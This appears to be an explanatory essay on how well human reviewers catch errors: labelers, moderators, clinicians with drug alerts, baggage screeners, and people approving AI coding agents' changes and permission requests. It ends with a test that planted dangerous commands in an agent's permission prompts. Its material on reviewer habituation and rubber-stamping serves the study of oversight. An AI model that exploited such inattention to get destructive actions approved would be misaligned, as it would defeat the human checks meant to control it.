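The studies may conflict partly because their labelers worked at different speeds. At just under 9 seconds per tweet, the Setswana students would take roughly 100 seconds to label 12 tweets, which is slower than the 90-second threshold that Zhao and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two interfaces differ, but both results are consistent with time mattering a great deal when labelers have too little of it to read the tweets, and very little once they have enough.

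The workers' incentives to hurry also differed. Zhao and colleagues paid by the task, so a worker who skipped the reading earned more per hour. The Setswana students, who had trained for the job, received an hourly wage, so rushing brought them no extra pay.

Studies that compare different people can also reach different results from studies that compare one person's fast and slow answers. A person's fastest labels include the careless ones, which lower agreement, and those for the easiest tweets, which raise it. If these two effects were about equally strong in the Setswana project, the researchers would have seen no link between speed and agreement, even if some of the fast labels were careless.

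The studies also defined good work differently. Rzeszotarski and Kittur had an answer key for two of their tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared each worker with a standard based on the workers' consensus and one expert's labels, so a worker who was right when most others were wrong could receive a lower score. Abdulmumin and colleagues measured only agreement.

Agreement can differ widely from accuracy. If two labelers each get 90 percent of yes-or-no cases right and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 82 percent of cases. If they instead share a mistaken rule that makes both wrong on the same 20 percent of cases, they will agree every time. Speed could therefore reduce accuracy without reducing agreement, for instance if hurried labelers all start calling unclear tweets neutral.

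### Filters that remove dissenters

If time is a weak guide, a project manager might instead remove the people whose labels differ most from everyone else's. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested this approach in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), using two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified spammers, meaning people whose answers failed the researchers' quality checks. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and 19 were spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers gave their opinions about the work, and 40 were spammers.

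Fleisig and colleagues ranked the workers with three common methods and removed those with the lowest scores. One method measured how much each person agreed with each of the others, and the other two used more elaborate estimates of reliability. On the harmful-language ratings, two of the methods did slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed a few percent of people. On the opinion survey, none of the methods did better than removing nobody, no matter how many people they removed. They often removed people who disagreed with the majority instead of spammers, so the remaining answers tended to be less varied.

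Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout. Filters for erratic answers can miss these spammers, because always choosing the most common answer produces a fair amount of agreement.

Suppose most raters consider 70 of 100 items safe and 30 harmful. A spammer who marks everything "safe" agrees with the majority on 70 items. A careful rater with a stricter standard marks all 30 harmful items as harmful, along with 40 that the majority considers safe, and agrees on only 60. A filter based on raw agreement would remove the careful rater first. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, a filter based on kappa also failed to find them, even though kappa corrects for chance agreement and so should give a rater no credit for always repeating the same answer.

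Tests with artificial spammers can also make detection look easier than it is, because real spammers were seldom random. Ye and colleagues added simulated workers who gave random ratings in the same proportions as the real population, and their model scored more than half of them as highly unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues' filters also worked well on random answers.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5 percent of the people in a dataset. That would be about six people in the first dataset and ten in the second, so even a filter that removed only spammers would miss at least two thirds of the spammers. They found only two suitable datasets, and some of the people identified as spammers may have been honest. They suggest adding other evidence, such as how long people spent or how they answered test questions with known answers.

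Filtering reviewers by agreement is risky for oversight because the careful ones may be in the minority. If four reviewers approve an action and a fifth blocks it, the fifth may be the only one who read the request, yet the filter would count the disagreement against them. Filtering by speed might avoid this, since Koriat and Adiv found that people tend to give minority answers more slowly.

### When a language model supplies the answer

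All of these methods assume that the person who clicks also made the judgment, but a worker can now paste an item into a language model and copy its answer. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers in its study used a language model to summarise abstracts. Workers may be less tempted to do this when labeling, because choosing a label takes less effort than writing a summary, but a model's work is also much harder to recognise in a single word.

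When workers get their answers from a model, response time no longer measures human attention. It includes time spent switching windows and waiting for the model, so a worker who never read the item can take as long as one who thought about it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur already listed automated work as a weakness of their method, and suggested looking for workers whose behavior varies too little from task to task. Their script would have recorded pasted text and switches to another window. But a worker who reads the model's answer on a phone produces neither, and honest workers also switch windows to look things up.

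Agreement among workers offers little protection against wrong labels, because workers who use the same model will tend to agree even when it is wrong. Abdulmumin and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on some of the Setswana tweets. It matched the students' majority label on 58 percent of them, or 63 percent when the instructions included a few examples. Judged by the students' labels, a worker who relied on the model would have mislabeled about four tweets in ten, however long they spent on each. Newer models may do better.

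A developer who pays for human review wants judgments that are independent of the AI system as well as accurate. If the reviewer asks a language model, the developer gets a model's opinion and believes it came from a person. If that model is the one under review, it may repeat the mistake the reviewer was supposed to catch.

### How much time do moderators have?

Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, cite earlier research in which content moderators made hundreds to thousands of decisions per shift under strict targets for speed and accuracy. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, 300 decisions would allow 96 seconds each, and 2,000 would allow about 14.

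Mihalache and Szostak also note that software increasingly handles the simple cases, leaving moderators with the gray areas. If a platform keeps the same speed targets, moderators have to make harder decisions in the same time, and a fast verdict on a harder case is more suspicious.

People still make most decisions about some kinds of content. According to *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the social media platform X reported in 2024 that 99.75 percent of its more than two million hate speech removals had required human moderators.

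It is less clear how long a moderator needs for such a decision. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how likely they are to be hateful and how much attention they attract, and moderators work down the list. They assumed that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour, or one every 36 seconds, and that three moderators review each tweet. They chose these figures to keep human error low and believe real platforms probably put in less effort.

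At that pace, one moderator completes 800 reviews in an eight-hour shift, enough for about 267 tweets because each needs three reviews. With the number of moderators the platform had reported, the simulated system prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets. The drawback of careful review is that moderators never reach the posts further down the list.

An invented example shows why a platform might accept hasty decisions. Suppose a moderator's list has 80 hateful posts among the first 800 and 30 among the next 800.

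| Time per post | Posts reviewed | Hateful posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 800 | 72 (90% of 80) | 14 (2% of 720) |
| 18 seconds | 1,600 | 77 (70% of 110) | 89 (6% of 1,490) |

The moderator's individual decisions are much worse at the faster pace. The moderator removes slightly more hateful posts, but also wrongly removes six times as many posts. A manager who counted only the hateful posts removed would conclude that working faster was an improvement.

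### How do platforms know when a moderator is wrong?

Platforms can check moderators' work by having auditors review some of their decisions. Yang, Smart and Theron, who work at Google, point out in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) that auditors also make subjective judgments. A moderator's accuracy score therefore measures how often the moderator agrees with the auditor.

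Suppose a moderator and an auditor each decide whether to remove a post, are each right 95 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of posts. If the platform measures accuracy by agreement with the auditor and sets a target of 95 percent, the moderator will usually miss it despite being right 95 percent of the time. The moderator also has a reason to predict the auditor's decision instead of judging the post.

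Yang and colleagues suggest looking for the questions that cause most of the disagreement. They illustrate this with artificial data in which three reviewers answer nine questions about each of 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.09 on one question and 0.65 on another. Disagreement concentrated on one question suggests that the question is badly designed, whereas a careless reviewer would presumably lower agreement on all of them. They also warn that seeing an earlier verdict may influence a reviewer, and propose testing this by showing the verdict to one group of reviewers and hiding it from another.

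Moderators disagree fairly often. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which volunteer Reddit moderators reviewed old comments from large forums on the site. When two moderators reviewed the same comment, they disagreed 13 percent of the time in one study and 23 percent in the other. In 26 to 28 percent of cases, their verdicts differed from what had actually happened to the comment. The original moderators may have been in a hurry, but they may also have known more about the situation or applied the rules in force at the time.

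Slower work would not remove all of this disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, using detailed guidelines based on Twitter's own policy. The labelers agreed only moderately (overall kappa of 0.50). If a moderator and an auditor disagree about a similar tweet, the disagreement alone is poor evidence that either was careless.

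Koshy and colleagues predict which cases moderators will disagree on and send those to a panel, whose members vote before seeing one another's votes. On a large dataset of toxic comments, sending a third of cases to panels produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset based on one Reddit forum's actual rule, they had to send 60 percent. The method gets second opinions on difficult cases, regardless of how quickly the first moderator answered. It would not catch a moderator who approves an obviously harmful post without reading it, because it would not predict disagreement on that post.

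We can learn even less about moderators from a platform's overall results. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80 percent of hateful tweets were still online after five months. Moderators may have seen some of these tweets and wrongly left them up, but they probably never saw many of them.

### Do tired or distressed moderators make more mistakes?

Park and colleagues measured mood, fatigue and accuracy in the same experiment. They asked 80 people to moderate 100 Korean comments, half of them hate speech, for a fictional news site. Eleven of the participants had worked as moderators. One group saw the original comments. For a second group, software hid the target of each comment, and for a third it softened offensive phrases but left the target visible. The fourth group saw comments with both changes and could click to reveal the original wording.

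Every group felt worse and more tired afterwards. Average scores on a fatigue questionnaire rose from 2–4 to 6–11, and changing the text made no clear difference. Average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent in all four groups. Half of the comments were hateful, so a person who removed nothing would have scored 50 percent.

On average, the groups left up between 29 and 46 percent of the hateful comments, and one person left up 99 percent. That person may have stopped reading, or may have read everything with a very narrow idea of what counts as hate speech, and their accuracy score would be about the same either way.

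None of this shows that fatigue caused mistakes. There was no rested group for comparison, and the accuracy figures cover the whole session, so we can't tell whether people did worse toward the end. There was also no group that moderated only harmless comments, so the tiredness could have come from reading hate speech or simply from making 100 decisions in a row.

The experiment shows how far people's reports can differ from measurements. Three quarters of participants agreed that softening the offensive phrases protected their well-being, but the groups that had this feature did not end up in a better mood or less tired than the control group. The questionnaires may have missed a real benefit, or participants may have overestimated the feature's effect. Similarly, moderators who say that quotas make them careless may well be right, but a platform cannot use their reports to measure how many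 mistakes the quotas cause.

Changing the text also lowered severity ratings. The control group rated the hateful comments 3.9 for severity on average, while the other groups rated them 3.6 or 3.7. Accuracy stayed about the same, but a platform that sets penalties by severity might punish people slightly less if its moderators saw softened text.

Mihalache and Szostak note that few studies have followed moderators over time, so researchers often rely on studies of emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. Those studies mainly concern stress and trauma, and people distressed by their work can still do it accurately.

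Platforms do not appear to publish error rates by how long moderators spent on each item. X has reported how many moderators it has for each language and how many posts it removed for hate speech, but neither figure shows whether its quick decisions were worse than its slow ones. A platform that keeps timing logs and audit results could find out by comparing how often auditors overturn the same moderator's fast and slow decisions on similar posts. The auditors would have to judge each post without seeing the original decision or how long it took.

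## When reviewers approve more over time, have they stopped looking or learned to trust?

People who review an AI system's work for months may approve more of it over time. They may have stopped looking closely, or they may have noticed that the AI makes fewer mistakes than it used to. Either would raise the approval rate, so you can't tell from the rate alone which happened.

### Two explanations for one approval rate

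Let d be the share of cases that are faulty and m the reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who never rejects a good case approves all the good cases (1 − d) and some of the faulty ones (dm), so

approval rate = 1 − d + dm.

Suppose 10 percent of cases are faulty and the reviewer misses 20 percent of those. The approval rate is then 92 percent. The table shows three ways it could rise.

| | Faulty cases (d) | Miss rate (m) | Approval rate | Faulty cases approved per 1,000 |
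|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 20% | 92% | 20 |
| The AI improves | 6.25% | 20% | 95% | 12.5 |
| The reviewer looks less | 10% | 50% | 95% | 50 |
| Both | 5% | 50% | 97.5% | 25 |

The second and third rows have the same approval rate, but four times as many faulty cases get through in the third. In the last row, the AI makes half as many errors as it did at the start, yet the reviewer lets more of them through. This could easily happen, since in Lijo's model checking stops being worth the time once the error rate falls below a threshold. A reviewer who correctly learns to trust the AI may therefore check less.

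Reviewers also reject good work, and they may learn to do so less often. If r is the share of good cases they reject, the approval rate becomes (1 − d)(1 − r) + dm. With the starting values above and r at 5 percent, the approval rate is 87.5 percent. It rises to 92 percent if the reviewer stops rejecting good cases, even though the AI is no better and the reviewer misses no more faults than before.

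### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of shift on GitHub, where developers share code and review each other's proposed changes. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

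| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

By the end, reviewers wrote 22 percent fewer inline comments, which are remarks attached to particular lines of code. Only 52 percent of people became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change.

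In most reviews that did not approve a change, the reviewer left comments without rejecting it. These comment-only reviews fell from about 61 to 52 percent of all reviews between the start and the end, which accounts for 9 of the 14.5 percentage points by which approvals rose. Some reviewers may therefore have begun clicking "approve" on changes that they would earlier have only commented on.

The median time to review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. This is the time between the agent submitting the change and the reviewer submitting the review, so the increase may reflect longer waits rather than greater care. Yu and colleagues suggest that backlogs grew or that people gave routine agent changes a lower priority. They conclude that reviewers spent less time actively inspecting code, but they did not measure inspection time.

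Their main evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if reviewers had simply learned to trust the agents, approvals would have risen while code inspection stayed as thorough as before.

But the number of comments depends on how many faults there are as well as on how hard someone looks. In the example at the start of this section, the reviewer catches faults in d(1 − m) of all cases, or 8 in every 100. When approval rises to 95 percent, they catch 5 in every 100, whether the AI has improved or the reviewer is missing more. If people comment mainly on the faults they catch, both explanations predict the same drop in comments, and both predict the largest drop among the people whose approvals rose most.

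Yu and colleagues' other checks rule out some alternatives. The changes did not get smaller over the period, so reviewers were not approving more because they had less to read. Reviewers also did not become more lenient about everything. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while the rate for agents' code rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. But better agents would also produce this contrast. Reviewers also approved agents' code less often than people's at first, so some of the rise may have come from reviewers correcting excessive suspicion.

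The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. They fitted a model for each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with experience for 65 percent of them, but with the date for only 46 percent. If the agents had improved through updates, the date should have mattered more. However, experience and date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, which is very little data for telling the two effects apart. Experience can also improve the code, since a developer who has worked with an agent for months may give it clearer instructions.

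Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four of the main agents were updated during 2025 and that they had no direct measure of code quality. If the code got better, it was reasonable for reviewers to approve more of it. The study shows that reviewers' behavior changed, but offers only weak evidence that the cause was habituation rather than justified trust. The researchers recommend a second look at long runs of approvals, but better agents would also produce such runs.

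### How long clinicians look at alerts

Hospitals have a much longer record of people dismissing repeated prompts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Many hospitals worry about alert fatigue, in which clinicians get so many irrelevant alerts that they start to ignore the important ones too.

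Dwell time, the time from when an alert appears to when the clinician closes it, measures attention better than review time on GitHub does, because the alert interrupts someone who is already at the screen. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues cite work by McDaniel and colleagues on more than 100,000 alerts at a US children's hospital, where the median dwell time was 8 seconds. Clinicians spent 7 seconds on frequent alerts and 11 on those that appeared only once.

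In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.2 million alerts in the Duke University health system and found even shorter dwell times. Clinicians closed 67 percent of alerts about hospital inpatients in under 3 seconds. The median dwell time for a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure was 10 seconds for the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there.

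Elias and colleagues could not rule out that clinicians had learned to recognise the alerts and respond properly within that time. Some alerts were very short. One common seven-word alert said that the patient's eyes were dilated and asked the clinician to offer sunglasses. A typical college student could read it in about 1.5 seconds. A warning about the wrong type of blood product had 30 words, which would take the same reader more than 6 seconds. Clinicians did spend longer on safety alerts like this one, with a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 for the others, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a typed answer.

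Baysari and colleagues tested whether frequent alerts make people worse at responding to them. They asked 127 university students who had never used prescribing software to order 60 drugs for fictional patients. Depending on the group, 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders triggered an alert. Everyone then placed 20 more orders with the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error.

| Alerts in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Correct responses in the second phase |
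|---|---|---|
| 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 87% |
| 50% of orders | 10.8 seconds | 91% |
| 80% of orders | 10.2 seconds | 86% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on later ones, but they were not detectably less accurate. The time spent on an alert also did not predict whether the response was correct. Much of the speedup therefore seems to have come from practice with the alerts, although all the students were told to work as fast as possible, which may have hidden some differences.

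The students' odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times higher when they should have overridden the alert than when they should have cancelled the order. Given their overall accuracy of 88 percent, this implies that they were right about 95 percent of the time when they should have overridden and 81 percent when they should have cancelled. They therefore let through roughly one real error in five, and their dwell times did not reveal this.

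### Is it workload or repetition?

Alert fatigue has at least two possible causes. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

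Clinicians who had more patients or visits were not detectably more or less likely to accept reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

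If repetition over time wears down attention, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues found this pattern in only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination in people over 65. They think acceptance fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. If so, clinicians were adjusting to a change in what their patients needed.

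Six reminders are not many, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 a year, so they may have been used to dismissing reminders before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate did fall, from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, for alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial.

Overrides of repeated reminders are hard to interpret for the same reason as rising approvals. After clinicians overrode a reminder once, they overrode 88 percent of its repeats for that patient. They may have clicked without reading, or remembered deciding that this patient did not need the test. Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as probably uninformative, but with more than a million alerts they could not check whether each repeat was.

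### Did the alerts deserve a response?

Other researchers have checked this by having pharmacists or doctors judge from patients' records whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29 and 100 percent of those overrides appropriate. Much of this variation comes from the type of alert. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) found that at one American hospital, 98 percent of overrides were appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, compared with 2 percent for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function.

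A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor. In Leuven, Belgium, doctors overrode 88 percent of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, even though they had to type a reason and enter a password for each one. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 97 percent of them. Half of the alerts concerned two blood thinners. The software raised an alert if a doctor prescribed both within a week, even when one was replacing the other and the patient never took them together.

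But poor alerts and poor attention can occur together, and seem to have done so in a Seoul emergency department. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), three clinicians reviewed 382 alerts about drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode.

| | Doctor overrode the alert | Doctor did not override it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant alerts (28) | 15 | 13 |
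| Irrelevant alerts (354) | 340 | 14 |

Only 7 percent of the alerts were relevant, so most of the overrides were justified. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, a miss rate of 54 percent.

The override rate of 93 percent barely reflects this. With everything else the same, the rate would have been 89 percent if the doctors had acted on all 28 relevant alerts and 96 percent if they had ignored them all. When few cases are faulty, perfect vigilance and complete inattention produce overall rates that differ by only a few percentage points.

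Judging the overrides does not solve the problem either. Of the 355 overrides, 340 (96 percent) were justified, almost the same share as in Leuven, but this doesn't give us the miss rate, which is the share of relevant alerts that doctors overrode. To calculate the miss rate in Leuven, we would also need to know how many of the accepted alerts were relevant. If all of them were, and the pharmacists' recommendations identify the mistaken overrides, the miss rate was about 19 percent. If only half were, it was about 32 percent.

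The Seoul miss rate is uncertain. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 70 percent. The three clinicians also agreed only modestly about which responses were appropriate (kappa of 0.28).

Unjustified overrides matter even when they are a minority. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides*, examined 2,448 overrides in intensive care and judged 82 percent appropriate. Actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By these figures, the 18 percent judged inappropriate accounted for more than half of the harmful or potentially harmful events.

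### Alert fatigue without a measure

Despite this long record, researchers rarely say what would count as alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a way to measure alert fatigue, by counting alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. A clinician quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that the alerts caused no fatigue because they were ineffective and staff did not rely on them. That clinician may override as many alerts as an exhausted colleague.

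Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other influences. This measure is better than counting overrides, but like overall accuracy, it can hide inattention when most alerts are irrelevant. The Seoul doctors responded appropriately to 353 of 382 alerts, or 92.4 percent. If they had overridden every alert without reading it, they would have been right about the 354 irrelevant ones, or 92.7 percent of the total. The measure would work if researchers calculated it only for the relevant alerts.

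### Why practitioners approve agents' requests

Reviewers can sometimes explain why they approve so much. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle AI agents' permission requests. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

About 48 percent of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About a third also said they stepped back once an agent had performed reliably, which is closer to learned trust.

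The interviews contain both explanations, sometimes from the same person. One practitioner paid less attention after an agent had worked well several times, but also said of its repeated requests, "after that, I stopped caring". Others gave reasons that had little to do with the agent's reliability. One approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Three paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, where a mistake could do less damage.

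Most practitioners also checked some requests more carefully than others. About 77 percent said they took more care when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. A person who does this may approve most requests in a second and still catch the dangerous ones. But they have to read at least part of a request to notice that it is unusual.

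Like the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, these answers are weak evidence of how common each reason is. Salerno and colleagues think a third is probably an underestimate of how many had become less careful. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check in the survey, which was sensible for data quality but may have removed some of the people most likely to approve requests unread.

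Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions which requests to approve automatically. If the user had stopped reading requests before approving them, such a system would learn to approve similar ones automatically.

They also cite a 93 percent approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By the formula, the rate would be 93 percent if 7 percent of requests were bad and users caught all of them, or if 14 percent were bad and users caught half.

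### Testing reviewers on cases of known quality

To separate the explanations, someone has to know which cases are faulty without relying on the reviewer's verdict, then compare how often the reviewer misses faults early on and later. The miss rate on comparable faulty cases should stay about the same if approvals rose because the AI improved, but should rise if the reviewer has stopped looking. Known good cases are useful too, because a reviewer who has learned to stop rejecting sound work will reject fewer of them without missing more faults.

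The early and late cases have to be equally difficult. As an AI system improves, it may make only subtle mistakes, and a reviewer who is as careful as ever would miss a larger share of them. Using the AI's natural errors from each period could therefore make a diligent reviewer look careless. Drawing both sets at random from one collection of faulty cases would avoid this.

The comparison also needs a fair number of faulty cases. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20 in the first month and 10 out of 20 in the sixth, chance could still explain the difference. If the reviewer misses 8 out of 40 and then 20 out of 40, chance is an unlikely explanation. The median reviewer in Yu and colleagues' study had only 17 reviews in seven months, so if a tenth of the changes were faulty, that person would have seen about two faulty ones. At the same fault rate, all 400 reviewers together would have made more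 than 1,100 reviews of faulty changes, plenty to compare early and late miss rates if someone went back and identified the faulty changes.

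## What do planted errors reveal that timing does not?

Planted errors directly measure how often a reviewer misses faults, because whoever planted them knows which cases are faulty. A reviewer who approves a planted request to delete the live database has missed a fault, however long they spent on it.

To run a planted-error test, someone prepares cases with known faults, mixes them with real ones, makes sure that approving them has no consequences, and counts how many the reviewers catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this at an American hospital with 50 mammograms that showed cancer. They gave each one a fictitious patient name and kept the verdicts out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report on it. Such a test is easier to arrange with an AI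 agent, because the software can display a dangerous command in the permission dialog while the agent waits to run a harmless one.

Evans and colleagues also planted 50 normal mammograms. Without them, a radiologist who called every image abnormal would have had a perfect score.

### Test questions for paid labelers

Labeling platforms have long used planted cases, which they call gold questions. *All That Glitters is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) reports that CrowdFlower by default gave each worker ten gold questions at the start and one in every ten tasks after that. Workers had to get 70 percent of the gold questions right.

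Ten questions with a pass mark of seven make a rough filter. If the questions are yes-or-no, a worker who guesses at random will pass about 17 percent of the time, while a conscientious worker with 85 percent accuracy will fail about 5 percent of the time. If each question has four options, fewer than one guesser in 200 will pass.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so someone who labels 400 items should get 20. The rule comes from research on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product. A platform also needs a large pool of test questions, because workers notice and flag repeated ones.

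Sometimes the test question is at fault. *SemStyle* (2018) paid CrowdFlower workers to judge image captions and used test questions that had seemed clear. Workers consistently got a few of them wrong, so the researchers revised or removed those. An oversight team should do the same if nearly everyone misses the same planted error, since the supposedly dangerous action may be harmless, or the dialog may not show enough for a reviewer to recognise the danger.

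Planted cases and response times tend to agree on average. For *QAScore* (2022), workers rated 20 questions about a passage. Nine were there only to check the raters, some of them repeats and others deliberately bad. Workers who passed the check usually took longer than those who failed. But some quick workers may have passed and some slow ones may have failed, and a time limit would have misjudged both. The check also took up almost half of the ratings.

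### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for decades. Threat image projection is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately tells them whether the item was an added image. If it was, they inspect the bag again with the image removed.

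In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) asked whether the results could be used to distinguish good screeners from poor ones. They compared each screener's detection rate on even days with their rate on odd days. The two rates should be strongly correlated if they measure something stable about the screener.

| | Hand luggage | Checked luggage |
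|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 333 | 74 |
| Share of images that were planted | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 |
| False threats | Standard set, very high detection rate | Harder set, lower detection rate |
| Correlation after one month | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Correlation over the whole study | 0.33 (7 months) | 0.94 (16 months) |

In hand luggage, nearly everyone caught nearly all the false threats, so the small differences between people were mostly luck. The checked-luggage test was harder and also fairer, because each false bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, whereas the hand-luggage software inserted threats into whichever bag was passing.

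Easy plants are still useful for finding people who are not looking at all. They just can't rank the people who are.

A much larger study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, found that harder false threats work for hand luggage too, given enough of them. It analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, took about 100 false threats per person. By the last half-year it took 189, because detection rates had risen and the screeners had become harder to tell apart.

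Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a poor score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 took 357 false threats per person in the first half-year and 728 in the last, but the average screener saw 345 in six months.

The researchers also checked whether catching false threats predicts catching real ones. The airport had sent people through security with real prohibited items 1,184 times, and the screeners caught 79 percent of them. A screener whose detection rate on false threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent higher odds of catching a real item. The false threats therefore measured a relevant skill, but they overstated how well screeners detect real items, because screeners caught a larger share of the false ones. One likely reason is that some false images look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite a study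 at an international airport in which screeners judged about a third of the false images unrealistic.

Detection rates for the false threats rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of its images each year, so some could have stayed in use for years.

Planted threats can also reveal changes within a shift. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload detected 2 percent fewer planted threats after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance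 changes over time.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports the largest published test of this kind on people who supervise an AI agent. Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs many commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks those commands instead and blocks any it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether this check was at least as safe as a typical user.

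A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a study they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

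The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers blocked. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
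| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

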